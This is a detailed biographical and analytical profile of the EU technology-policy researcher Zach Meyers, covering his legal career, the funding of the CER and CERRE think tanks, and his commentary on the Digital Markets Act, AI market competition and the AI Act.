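# Zach Meyers: career, publications and commentary on EU technology policy

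## Legal career, think-tank posts and who funds the think tanks

Zach Meyers is an Australian-trained competition and regulatory lawyer who works on European Union policy towards technology companies. He is director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. He is also a non-resident associate fellow of the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank with offices in London, Brussels and Berlin. He was on the CER's staff from 2021 to 2025. Much of his published work is about how the EU should regulate digital markets and artificial intelligence, and how far Europe can or should reduce its dependence on American technology.

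Meyers spent a decade advising companies and governments on questions similar to those policymakers and journalists now ask him about how such rules will work in practice. In April 2024 he gave evidence to the European Affairs Committee of the UK House of Lords on why Britain would struggle to gain economically from dropping the EU's data protection rules. The Centre for European Reform's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records two Brussels launches of his policy papers that year, each with a European Commission official and a member of the European Parliament on the panel. The press list on CERRE's *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* page shows that the Financial Times, Associated Press and The Parliament quoted him in June 2026.

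### The law behind the commentary

Competition law prohibits cartels (agreements between rivals to fix prices or share out customers), abuses of market power and mergers that would harm competition. Authorities mostly enforce it case by case, after the conduct has happened or when companies notify a deal. Under economic regulation, a regulator sets rules in advance on prices, access or conduct in markets where competition is weak. Many of those markets are network industries, such as telecoms, energy, payments and airports, which are built on shared infrastructure.

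To see the difference, suppose a former state telephone company owns the only line into most homes. Rival broadband providers cannot afford to dig up every street, so they have to rent the line, at €18 a month. The owner sells its own broadband to households for €20. A rival that needs another €5 a month per customer to run its service would lose €3 a month on each customer if it matched that price. Under competition law, an authority could investigate the owner for abusing its position, but it could impose a fine or order a change only after showing that the company was dominant and that its pricing shut rivals out. This can take years, and by then the rival may have gone bankrupt.

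Under economic regulation, the regulator would require the owner to rent out its lines and would set the rent, at perhaps €12, before any dispute arose. That is quicker, but a rent set too high keeps rivals out, and one set too low gives the owner and everyone else little reason to build a better network.

A business that needs an app store to reach customers is in much the same position as the broadband rival that needs a copper line. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law of 2022 that sets conduct rules in advance for the largest digital platforms, applies the regulator's method to companies that the EU had until then pursued mainly through competition cases. A lawyer from the regulated sectors would ask of such a law whether rivals really can't duplicate the facility, what forced access will do to investment, and whether the regulator knows enough to write the rule now. The analogy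 is limited because a platform's owner redesigns it constantly, while a copper line does the same job for decades. Many digital services also charge their users nothing, which leaves no obvious price to regulate.

### From Melbourne to Brussels

Meyers graduated from the University of Melbourne in 2008 with a Bachelor of Arts and a law degree (LLB) with first-class honours, according to *Zach Meyers*, his author page at Transnational Dispute Management, a journal for specialists in international disputes. He also holds a Master of Public and International Law and a diploma in French from Melbourne, and a graduate diploma in legal practice from the College of Law, which trains Australian law graduates for practice. The page gives no year for these qualifications.

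He then worked for more than ten years as a competition and regulatory lawyer in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. His biography on the Centre for European Reform's *Zach Meyers* page lists his particular expertise as economic regulation and network industries, such as telecoms, energy, payments, financial services and airports. Besides private clients, he advised regulators, the World Bank and the governments of several developing countries on competition reforms in regulated sectors. This public work is the closest part of his legal career to what he does now, because it dealt with what the rules should be and not only with how clients should comply with them.

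None of his published biographies names the law firms he worked for or his private clients, or gives the dates of his moves between countries. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether he ever acted for or against a company he now writes about.

Meyers joined the Centre for European Reform (CER) as a research fellow in the spring of 2021. Its annual report for that year, *How the world has changed in 25 years*, described him as a competition lawyer working on "Big Tech and network industries". His first CER paper, published that April, covered American proposals on digital services taxes and minimum corporate tax rates. By December he had published eleven pieces, three of them with colleagues. Several were on subjects close to his old legal practice. One argued that Europe did not need its own rival to Visa and Mastercard, another explained why British mobile customers would soon pay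 to roam in the EU, and a third, with Ian Bond and Elisabetta Cornago, examined the jump in energy prices.

The Centre for European Reform (CER) has not published the months of Meyers's promotions. It listed him as a research fellow in its February 2022 annual report and as a senior research fellow in the February 2023 press listings on its *Zach Meyers* page. He was assistant director in 2024-25, and a CER podcast used that title in April 2024, so the second promotion probably came in early 2024. He wrote nine of the sixteen papers CER lists under his name for 2024 with colleagues, so anyone citing CER work as "Meyers's view" needs to check the byline.

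He left the staff in January 2025. According to CER's *Annual report 2025* (2026), he "went to Brussels" to become director of research at CERRE. There is no record of which CER office he worked from before that, or how he divided his time between London and Brussels, because the staff lists do not give researchers' offices.

According to the biography on CERRE's *Zach Meyers* page, he has "a wide remit" there, which includes managing cross-sector programmes and projects. The same page lists twelve publications and other items dated between January 2025 and April 2026, without authors' names. A research director may have written a report, managed it or only spoken at its launch, so authorship can be confirmed only from each report's title page.

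Meyers continued to write for CER as a fellow after leaving its staff. In 2025 it published four more papers that he wrote or co-wrote: a conference report in May, a short commentary in July, and longer policy briefs in October and December. He was the sole author of only the July commentary. The Bennett School's profile at Cambridge, *Zach Meyers*, lists both of his affiliations. His recent work is therefore published by two institutions that raise money differently and make different promises about it.

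### How the two think tanks differ

The two think tanks' names are easy to mix up. CER's biography of Meyers calls his present employer, CERRE, the Centre *for* Regulation in Europe (it should be "on"), and CERRE's biography calls his former employer, CER, the Centre *on* European Reform (it should be "for").

CER is a policy think tank that published its first pamphlets in 1996 and opened offices in London in 1998, Brussels in 2017 and Berlin in 2018. It describes itself as "pro-European but not uncritical". It covers subjects from the war in Ukraine to electricity trading, and in 2025 its staff of twelve produced 52 papers and held 53 events. Researchers publish under their own names and argue for particular policies. Companies and foundations fund most of this work through donations, and some sponsor individual projects and events.

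CERRE is closer to a research association and has a narrower focus, the regulation of network and digital industries. It is a non-profit association under Belgian law whose members include regulators, the companies they regulate, universities and other institutions. According to CERRE's policy on transparency and independence, regulators and corporate members have the same representation and rights. Around 30 research fellows at universities, led by an academic director and co-directors, do the research, and a senior academic reviews each piece.

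A CER paper is an argument by the people who signed it. A CERRE report also has named authors, but it comes out of a project whose supporting organisations sit on a steering committee. These organisations often have opposed interests, and may include both a telecoms regulator and a telecoms operator.

### Technology companies' money

The donors CER names publicly include the largest American technology companies. CER groups members into bands by contribution size and lists supporters of projects and events separately. The bands have no currency sign, though CER keeps its accounts in pounds.

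| Company | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Member, 21-50K | Member, 30-50K | Member, 30-50K; also projects or events |
| Apple | Member, 21-50K | Member, 30-50K; also projects or events | Member, 30-50K; also projects or events |
| Google | Not listed | Member, 30-50K; also projects or events | Member, 30-50K |
| Meta (Facebook in 2021) | Member, 21-50K | Not listed | Member, 30-50K |
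| Microsoft | Events only | Member, 30-50K | Member, 30-50K |

The undated *Corporate members* list on the Centre for European Reform's website differs slightly from its latest annual report. The list puts Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the 30-50K band and leaves out Google.

In 2024 four of the five companies were members in the top band. If the figures are in pounds, together they paid between £120,000 and £200,000 in membership contributions, or roughly 9 to 14 per cent of CER's total income of £1,402,390. This excludes any project or event money from Apple and Google, for which CER gives no amounts. No single company gives nearly enough to cover CER's running costs, but the companies' combined funding would be hard to replace, especially as CER spent about £18,000 more than it received that year.

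Membership also brings some contact with researchers. CER holds webinars for its members, and in June 2021 Meyers and his colleague John Springford gave one on the G7 and international tax reform. Amazon, Apple and Facebook were members that year and had an obvious interest in the subject. This contact does not in itself mean that donors shape the research.

CER takes money from a wide variety of sources so that no one member can influence its conclusions, and it asks members to respect its control over research priorities and publications. CERRE's rules are more detailed, perhaps because its sponsors are more involved in the work. Membership fees made up 46 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and the rest came from contributions to research projects. Members have a say in planning the work programme. Sponsors may read and comment on a draft before publication, and the researchers must consider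 every comment but are free to reject it. All communication between sponsors and academics goes through CERRE's staff. The academic lead, the academic director or co-directors, and the director general have the final say on a project. Meyers's post, director of research, is not included. Each report names the organisations that supported it and sat on its steering committee, and researchers have to declare conflicts of interest.

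Critics of the industry's lobbying make two complaints about arrangements like these, one of which is secrecy. *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, a page from AALEP, an association of public policy advocates in Brussels, objects that ties between technology companies and think tanks are often unclear, which lets companies present their interests as the view of independent experts. The page lists Google and Facebook beside CERRE.

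Both institutions disclose their funders fairly well. CER publishes its donors' names and donation bands every year, except for the few who prefer to stay anonymous (one in 2024 and two in 2025). CERRE names each report's backers in the report itself, where readers are most likely to see them. CERRE's practice is more useful because it connects the money to a particular piece of work, whereas CER's annual list doesn't show which company, if any, helped pay for which project.

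The other complaint is harder to answer because disclosure doesn't address it. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, describes in *Innovation or irrelevance* how the largest technology companies have framed the EU's choice as one between innovation and irrelevance. One of its examples is from August 2022, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, attacked the DMA for favouring "precaution over innovation". According to SOMO, such groups are a small fraction of the organisations whose work supported the industry's lobbying.

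Funding can have this effect without anybody changing a sentence for money. A company can give to think tanks that already lean its way, and they can then hire more people and hold more events. Editorial independence, even when strictly enforced, does not protect against that kind of selection. Having a wide range of donors does not help much either if the donors agree. CERRE's mixed committees are a real check when an operator and its rival want opposite things. They are a weaker check on a question such as whether the EU regulates too much, because most companies would give the same answer and only the regulators on the committees might give another.

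CER and CERRE present their rules as standing policy, and neither text is a reply to a particular critic. The criticism is aimed at the institutions and their funding, not at Meyers himself. His own papers are better evidence of whether his conclusions match the donors' wishes, and they do so only in part. In May 2024 he argued that the EU and UK competition authorities were too intent on limiting the role of large American companies in AI, a view those companies probably welcomed. In January 2025, his last month on CER's staff, he warned the same companies that using Donald Trump to undermine EU technology rules would bring short-term relief and then a global backlash against them.

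## Work on competition in digital and AI markets

Meyers has written about the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since it was a draft. He thinks competition law alone cannot deal with the most entrenched platforms, but he has also complained for years that the DMA covers too much and is too inflexible. In his work on artificial intelligence, he also worries about entrenchment, but much less, because he thinks no company has won that market yet.

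### How the DMA works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DMA. It first designates gatekeepers, the companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 3 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or has a market value of at least €75 billion. One of its platform services must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years. A company can contest the presumption but must provide the evidence.

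Designation applies to individual services, and the company then has six months to comply with a list of rules. For example, it may not use the sales data of merchants on its marketplace to compete against them, and it may not rank its own services above rivals' in its search results. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach, or 20 per cent for a repeat offence. In April 2025 it imposed the first fines, of €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta.

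Under these rules, the Commission does not have to prove dominance and harm, which is slow work in a competition case. In 2010 it opened a competition case about Google favouring its own shopping service, and it did not impose a fine until 2017. Speed was a major reason for the DMA, as the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2024) explained. But the rules also catch some conduct that does no harm, because a gatekeeper cannot defend a practice by showing that it benefits consumers, as it could in a competition case. Much of Meyers's criticism is about this drawback.

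### Who should count as a gatekeeper

In May 2021, when the DMA was still a proposal, Meyers accepted most of the Commission's diagnosis in *Taming ‘Big Tech’* (Meyers, 2021). Google had held at least 89 per cent of online search since 2009, so the threat of a new rival probably no longer put enough pressure on it. But he objected that the draft would cover too many companies. The rules would make some services slightly worse (iPhone owners, for instance, would be less sure of the quality of their apps), and he thought this worthwhile only where the rules created competition that would not otherwise exist.

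Amazon was his main example of a company that might not belong on the list. A shopper who finds a product there can buy it elsewhere in a few clicks, and Amazon had only 13.7 per cent of e-commerce worldwide. The worldwide figure is weak support for the argument, since a merchant in Germany depends on Amazon's share of German online shopping. Meyers had a stronger argument about messaging. Most people use several messaging apps, he pointed out, so WhatsApp's size alone is little evidence of whether its owner is entrenched. Five years later, in *DMA@2*, a book to which Meyers contributed a different chapter, de Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2026) cited a German survey in which 73 per cent of messaging users had more than one service. About two years after the deadline for gatekeepers to let other messaging services connect with theirs, only two small providers had used this right under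 the DMA.

Meyers wanted lawmakers to start with platforms that rely on advertising, as the UK was then planning to do, which would probably have covered only Google and Facebook. He argued in *How the Digital Markets Act can tame big tech* that there was good evidence of artificially high prices in digital advertising, and more competition between online marketplaces. He also asked lawmakers to drop the power to designate companies that might become entrenched "in the near future". They adopted neither proposal. The final Act raised the financial thresholds slightly, from €6.5 billion and €65 billion, but it still covers a long list of services, and in September 2023 the Commission designated both Amazon's marketplace and WhatsApp.

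He did not oppose the law, however. *No pain, no gain?* (Meyers, January 2022) argued that the DMA could increase innovation, in response to critics who expected it to do the opposite.

### Microsoft and Activision

In April 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the maker of *Call of Duty*. It was concerned about competition in cloud gaming, where players stream games from remote servers. The Commission shared this concern but cleared the deal after Microsoft promised to license Activision's games to rival streaming services for ten years.

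In *The UK's Microsoft/Activision decision shows the EU how to regulate big tech*, Meyers supported the CMA's decision to block the deal. He argued that someone would have to police Microsoft's ten-year promise in a market that may change considerably over that time, and he saw the same fault in the DMA's permanent rules. A block requires only a single intervention. He wanted the CMA to use its coming powers over digital markets in the same spirit, to "act boldly and then get out of the way".

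Microsoft proposed a new deal in August that would give the French publisher Ubisoft the streaming rights to Activision's games outside the European Economic Area. City AM's *The CMA's hardball approach to the Microsoft deal paid off* (2023), an opinion piece that CER also published, suggested that British gamers might now have more choice than European ones. In the Financial Times' *The newfound influence of the UK’s competition watchdog* (2023), Meyers called the outcome "not a bad one" but said of the process that the CMA "has not covered itself in glory". The CMA seems to have partly agreed, since Fortune's *Microsoft-Activision Blizzard deal criticism sparks U.K. overhaul of merger assessment regime* (2023) reported in November that the regulator would let companies propose remedies earlier.

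I would not carry the lesson much beyond mergers, though.

Authorities had to choose between standing rules, a long competition case and a break-up to address Google's hold on online search, because that hold did not depend on a pending deal they could block.

### Making the large companies compete with each other

The day before gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA, in March 2024, Meyers turned to a different weakness. His article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, CEPA's *Will Europe’s DMA Promote Gatekeeper Competition?*, argues that lawmakers had thought too much about small companies taking on giants and too little about giants that avoid fighting each other. (CEPA disclosed CER's technology-company members underneath.)

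The Commission had already shown some flexibility. It did not designate Microsoft's Edge browser or Bing search engine, so Microsoft could keep promoting them to Windows users, probably their only chance of gaining ground on Google. But it felt compelled to designate Apple's Safari, although Google's Chrome is much bigger. Apple now had to offer iPhone owners a choice of browsers, and many might pick Chrome. Meyers had a similar worry about the ban on Google favouring its own services in search results. The ban makes sense where Google could drive out smaller rivals, but it also makes it harder for Google to promote a challenger such as Google Docs against Microsoft Office.

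The Safari example is weaker than it looks. Safari is a challenger when all devices are counted together, but on an iPhone it is the default that other browsers have to displace. A choice screen also gives small browsers a chance. Meyers did, however, support forcing Apple and Google to allow other app stores, because switching between iPhone and Android is so much trouble that the two companies have little reason to compete on fees.

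Two months later, Meyers (2024) applied the same idea to AI in *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*. He found fierce competition to build foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The CMA had counted 330 of them. Large technology companies had supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that small AI companies raised in 2023, which he read as a sign of rivalry as well as of influence. He feared that the large companies would later settle into "peaceful co-existence", as when Google pays Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine, which reduces Apple's interest in building its own.

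Meyers took three of the authorities' worries seriously. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing and could withhold computing power from AI start-ups. Large companies could use products such as Windows or an app store to decide which AI services reach the public. Partnerships could also let large companies steer start-ups away from ideas that threatened the larger firms. Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had clearly given it influence over OpenAI, though he thought the deal had also prompted a wave of innovation. He wanted rules that let customers switch between AI and cloud services and stopped cloud companies from cutting off a start-up that became too disruptive. He also wanted authorities to worry less about size and more about whether an advantage had become impossible to overcome.

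### How competitive the AI market is

In 2025 Meyers and Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris, examined the question at greater length in two CERRE papers, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, published in June, described the market, and *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, published in July, discussed what authorities should do about it.

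Their argument depends on a distinction between static and dynamic competition. Static measures include the number of companies in a market today, their shares and their prices. Dynamic measures include investment, radical innovation and uncertainty about which products will succeed. Meyers and Bourreau found AI competitive on the static measures, with thousands of foundation models available, and even more so on the dynamic ones. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had produced a radical innovation. OpenAI, despite its close ties to Microsoft, had signed an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave, a specialist computing company. Most AI providers were selling at a loss, as companies often do when trying to create a market.

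Some of this evidence could support the opposite conclusion. Only companies with rich backers can sell at a loss for years, so doing so may deter rivals as well as attract customers. Thousands of models provide little competition if only a handful can do the most demanding work. CoreWeave is a new rival to the large cloud companies, but it has relied on early access to chips from Nvidia, one of its investors. The report describes Nvidia as apparently dominant in designing those chips.

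In November 2023, Meyers told EurActiv for its article *Are EU regulators ready for concentration in the AI market?* that it seemed "inevitable" that many AI companies would fall behind or sell themselves to bigger ones. By 2025, however, he and Bourreau saw no compelling reason to assume consolidation, citing the falling cost of developing AI and the success of relatively open models, which other companies can adapt instead of building their own.

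They did name three things that could harm competition later:

- **Withheld data or chips.** A company that controls specialised data or the best chips could refuse to supply AI developers, or supply them on bad terms. The report recommends examining such complaints one by one, and calls a broad intervention in chip design premature.
- **Barriers to switching computing provider.** Technical differences between clouds can trap a developer with one supplier. Authorities should apply the ban in the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, on charging customers to move their data out, and keep an eye on discounts that tie customers in.
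- **Regulatory burden.** Rules such as the AI Act could deter small companies from entering, so the authors want regulators to apply them proportionately.

They also proposed an industry scheme to let people take their chatbot history to a competing service. This seems to be one of their more useful ideas, because a chatbot that has learned a user's habits over two years is hard to leave even if a rival is better.

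The CMA was more worried. According to Bruegel, it warned in 2024 that a few large companies supplied AI developers with computing power, expertise and ways to make money, and might shape the market in ways that harm competition. *From open internet to open intelligence*, from the American think tank Brookings, objects on historical grounds that today's large platforms championed openness while they were growing and later turned to control, and that the same companies are now at the centre of AI. Meyers and Bourreau considered this danger and found little evidence of it so far. But a company that plans to restrict access only after it has grown will leave little evidence until then, so their finding should not reassure anyone for long.

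The two sides are partly looking at different layers of the industry. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still compete with Google to build the strongest models, which fits the report's optimism. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The June paper by Meyers and Bourreau also found that the three largest cloud companies appeared to be winning an even higher share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers. The case for strong competition is therefore better for models than for the computing power they run on. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, after its first review of the DMA in April 2026 the Commission planned to look at how cloud services and AI fit under the Act. Meyers and Bourreau had doubted that the Act was the best tool for dealing with large companies active at several layers.

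### The reply to Letta and Draghi

Two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, published reports in 2024 on how to revive the EU's economy. Both wanted the Commission to give more weight to innovation and growth when it enforces competition law. In *Competition policy must reflect Europe’s reality, not its aspirations*, published that October, Meyers (2024) agreed with their account of Europe's low productivity but not with this remedy. He argued that competition policy was not the main cause of the problem, and that loosening it risked bringing America's higher prices without its innovation. He wanted the EU to strengthen its capital markets and complete the single market first.

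The order matters because many European markets are still national. Suppose each of 27 countries has four mobile operators. A household in Lisbon can choose between only four, even though the European total of 108 looks far too high. If two of the four merge, the household loses an option and the new company gains no customers in Spain. Only in a real single market could the merger create a larger European company that still faced plenty of rivals. A year later, Meyers made much the same point about small national markets to Politico, in *No loosening competition rules* (2025).

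The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks Europe cannot be this patient. She argued in PYMNTS that competition policy should actively support growth, and that worrying about future market power in strategic sectors is "a rich-people's problem we can park for a while". In *Modernizing European Competition Policy* (2026), she expected the Commission's reform to change nothing. In her view, the EU spent 15 years trying to correct the conduct of large technology companies when their real power lay in infrastructure, which Europe failed to build. The European Round Table for Industry, a group of business leaders, also wants change, but insists in *In a changing global order, Europe must modernise its Competition Policy* that enforcement stay predictable and free from outside influence.

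Meyers has the stronger argument on national mergers, since nobody has explained how fewer operators in Portugal would make Europe more innovative. His timetable is the weak point, because the EU launched its plan for a capital markets union in 2015 and has still not finished it. "First" could therefore mean a very long wait.

His work on AI is also in some tension with his warning in Bloomberg's *Protecting consumers is not anti-growth* (2025) that assessing a deal "becomes very speculative" once a regulator has to balance several objectives. Six months later, he and Bourreau asked authorities to judge AI by investment, innovation and uncertainty, which are hardly easier to measure. His answer is that mature and fast-growing markets need different treatment. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which kind of market cloud computing is.

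### Recommendations on enforcing the DMA

In February 2026, Meyers and Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law at Tilburg, presented recommendations on DMA enforcement at CERRE's *Digital Platforms Summit 2026*. Meyers had written *Open Tech Platforms* (Meyers, 2026), on how gatekeepers open their systems to others, and Monti had co-written *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (de Streel and Monti, 2026), on the overlap between the DMA and other EU laws. CERRE republished both papers in *DMA@2* that April. Meyers addressed whether forced openness is a good idea at all in a separate report, *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (Cennamo and Meyers, 2026).

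The DMA entitles a smartwatch maker to the same iPhone functions that Apple's own watch uses, but it barely specifies who decides which functions those are or how much warning Apple must give before changing them. If Apple later changes the connection, the watch may stop working properly and the company would have to rebuild its software. Meyers argued that such uncertainty discourages businesses from investing in the opportunities the DMA is supposed to give them.

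Gatekeepers have mostly designed the solutions themselves, although their interests often conflict with those of businesses seeking access. The Commission can specify what a company must do, as it has for Apple, but it lacks the staff and expertise to do this in every case, and it is less politically independent than a telecoms regulator. It has also never declared any gatekeeper compliant. Meyers therefore wants gatekeepers to publish which functions and data are available, give notice of changes and meet business users regularly in standing forums. He also wants an independent expert to settle technical disputes. His proposals draw on the regulated sectors he used to advise. Telecoms regulators normally have four months to resolve an access dispute, and Britain's Open Banking scheme had a body that could impose a solution when banks and newcomers disagreed.

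Draft EU guidelines would stop a gatekeeper from asking whether a company receiving a user's data had suffered past breaches. Meyers finds this surprising, since criminals already pose as genuine services to get data. But he also thinks a gatekeeper that has vetted a developer should not then frighten users with warning screens.

The forums are the least convincing part of the plan. Mobile platforms have millions of registered developers who want different things. Meyers concedes that consensus is slow even in simpler industries, and delay usually benefits the gatekeeper. He suggests that the Commission treat a genuine attempt to balance everyone's views as a strong sign of compliance, which could reward a company for running meetings well. Gatekeepers would find it harder to delay if an expert had real power to decide disputes.

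De Streel and Monti's recommendations focus more on institutions. According to a summary by de Streel and colleagues, regulators should agree on single solutions where several laws apply, and in the longer term the EU might create an independent agency to enforce its digital rules. Such an agency would also address Meyers's complaint about the Commission's independence.

Nobody yet knows how well the DMA is working. Meyers warned in March 2024 that its vague aims would make success hard to judge, and the *DMA@2* chapter on evaluation, which he did not write, found that the available reports were a poor basis for measuring its effects. The Commission nevertheless called the Act "fit for purpose" in its review, published two days before the book. Enforcement has also slowed. IAI, an Italian international affairs institute, counted 1.34 formal decisions per month before Donald Trump's inauguration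 in January 2025 and 0.85 per month after it. This is a problem for Meyers's plan, because gatekeepers have less reason to compromise in a forum if they doubt the Commission will act when talks fail.

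## Work on the AI Act and the quality of EU regulation

Meyers approaches AI regulation largely as a question of economic growth. In *How Europe can make the most of AI*, Meyers and Springford (2023) argued that the EU should concentrate on getting businesses to use AI, because AI raises productivity only as it spreads. They admitted that any estimate of the size of this effect would be a guess. European companies tend to adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones. According to the Centre for European Reform's summary of the paper, only 8 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2021.

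*European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (Meyers, 2025) treats office software as a worrying precedent. American service companies learned to use it in the 1990s, but most European ones did not. The paper reports that productivity in services grew by 3.2 per cent a year in America between 1995 and 2005, against 0.9 per cent in Europe, which compounds to about 37 per cent and 9 per cent over the ten years.

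He doubts that regulation explains much of this, because Europe's productivity began to decline relative to America's in the 2000s, before the EU had any major digital law. He also cites a 2010 study in which American-owned firms in Britain used information technology better than local firms did, although both were under the same EU rules. The study is decent evidence about the past, but it predates nearly all the EU's digital rules, so it is of little use in judging the AI Act.

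### The plan for better regulation

"Better regulation" is the EU's name for its principles for making laws proportionate, predictable, consistent and based on evidence. Meyers (2024) set out a plan for the next European Commission in *Better regulation in Europe*, published that March. He thought the Commission had become more political under its last two presidents, and that the EU had therefore lost the advantage of a technocratic body that designed laws from evidence and cared less about short-term politics. He said the next president should insist on more money for the work or, since national budgets were tight, have the Commission do less and do it better.

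The plan opens with the finding that European businesses are far more likely than American ones to call regulation a major obstacle. Nine months later, Meyers cited a survey in which American firms were more likely to report regulation as a barrier to investment. His November 2025 paper on growth shows that both statements are true, because more American firms call regulation an obstacle of any size, while more European firms call it a major one.

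### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It treats some other uses as high-risk, including safety components in some products and tools that evaluate students. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, show that the systems comply before selling them, and monitor them afterwards. Systems that talk to people or generate images, sound or text are subject to transparency rules. All other AI systems face no extra rules before they go on sale.

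OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. ChatGPT did not suit this design because its underlying model had no single intended use and other companies could build it into their own products. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Most providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also mitigate those risks and report serious incidents.

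The dividing lines depend on the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under the Commission's guidelines, more than 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission and can rebut the presumption only "exceptionally". The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

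### What Meyers approves and what he criticises

Meyers gave his fullest assessments of the law in two pieces about six months apart: Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, a CER paper from December, and Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article for the journal *Intereconomics*. (In between his plan for better regulation and the CER paper, European Sources Online lists a July 2024 piece on British policy, *In the UK's Plans for AI, Brussels Still Looms Large*.)

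Meyers likes the AI Act's risk tiers because they leave most uses of AI almost unregulated, though he calls the categories crude. For instance, all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, however useful it might be. He also likes the Act's flexible wording. Providers of the riskiest models must "mitigate" risks but need not eliminate them, which may be impossible. The accuracy of a high-risk system must be "appropriate", so the standard can rise as the technology improves without amending the law.

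He also approves of the Act because it uses co-regulation, in which the law sets the outcomes, and industry and regulators work out the practical steps together. Under the Act, European standards bodies, where companies have a large say, write technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. AI companies know much more about their systems than regulators do, and they have a reason to propose credible standards because the Commission can reject weak ones.

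The AI Act's reliance on standards has worked badly so far. In December 2024 Meyers called the April 2025 deadline for them unrealistic. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. For more than two years, companies therefore had vaguely defined outcomes to meet without the practical detail that was supposed to make them manageable.

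Meyers mainly criticises the number of enforcers. Each member state appoints at least one authority to oversee the bodies that check AI systems and at least one to police the market. One country may choose its data protection agency and another its product safety regulator, and the two may interpret the same principle differently. Regulators within one country may also disagree over who oversees a product that crosses sectors. Meyers had seen the EU's data protection law suffer from such differences. His proposals have grown more ambitious. In December 2024 he suggested that countries centralise enforcement at home, as Spain planned to do, or find a quick way to settle inconsistencies. In 2025 he wanted a more assertive AI Office, and by that November he wanted a single European authority for the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content.

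He also objects to the Commission's power to widen the rules by adding uses to the high-risk list and changing which models count as posing systemic risk. A company might spend heavily on a low-risk product that later comes under tight supervision. Meyers asked the Commission to publish guidelines on how it would use these powers, and in the 2025 article he urged it to be cautious about using them for now.

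Meyers changed how he described the Act's approach to risk. In December 2024 he wrote that the Act "reflects the EU's precautionary approach to risk" and deliberately makes it harder for firms to experiment. In the 2025 article, he described the law as not "excessively precautionary" and placed it between that extreme and American techno-libertarianism. In a November 2025 paper, he and two CERRE colleagues denied that the Act takes a precautionary approach to innovation. The Act itself had not changed in the meantime. Meyers had moved from CER to CERRE, and he was now citing work by Pierre Larouche, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, who sees the Act as a call for companies to be "responsible" in balancing innovation and risk. Meyers did not explain the change. The first two statements are compatible, because a law can be precautionary without being excessively so, but the first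 is hard to reconcile with the third.

### Who shaped the code of practice

Because standards take years to develop and the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, the Act provided for a temporary code of practice. The voluntary code turns general duties into specific steps in areas such as disclosure, risk assessment and cybersecurity. It carries less legal weight than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

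In December 2024 Meyers thought the AI Office had "sensibly" abandoned its plan to draft the code mostly with AI companies behind closed doors, but had gone too far the other way. Nearly a thousand participants had a few months to agree on a text, with academics rather than technical experts in charge. Still, he praised the draft at the time for tying each measure to a provision of the Act. By mid-2025 he was harsher, calling the process a cautionary tale about abandoning real co-regulation, because the Commission had given civil society and others a significant say in a document that model providers and national regulators were meant to draft.

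Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, made nearly the opposite charge, accusing the large technology companies of using privileged access to the drafting to weaken the code. Both complaints could be true, because a consultation with a thousand participants gives each of them very little influence, while a company with its own channel to the drafters can still get its way.

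Article 56 supports Meyers's claim that the Act gives providers the larger role, since it lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up codes. But it also says that civil society, academics and independent experts may support the process, so including them was consistent with the law. He bases his case for co-regulation on companies knowing more than regulators. That is also the best reason to include other participants, since a company can use its knowledge to argue that a costly safeguard is impractical.

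### Why computing power is a poor measure of risk

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) is the most technical of Meyers's papers on the Act. He wrote it with Larouche and Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg. Amazon, Microsoft, TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT, all CERRE members, gave the project support or input.

Technological neutrality is the principle that a law should not favour one technology or business model over another without good reason. Meyers and colleagues give an example from telecoms. The EU's 2002 definition of a communications service seemed neutral but left out internet calls, which hardly existed yet. Skype later offered much the same service as a telephone company without some of the same obligations, and the two sides argued about this until the EU rewrote the definition.

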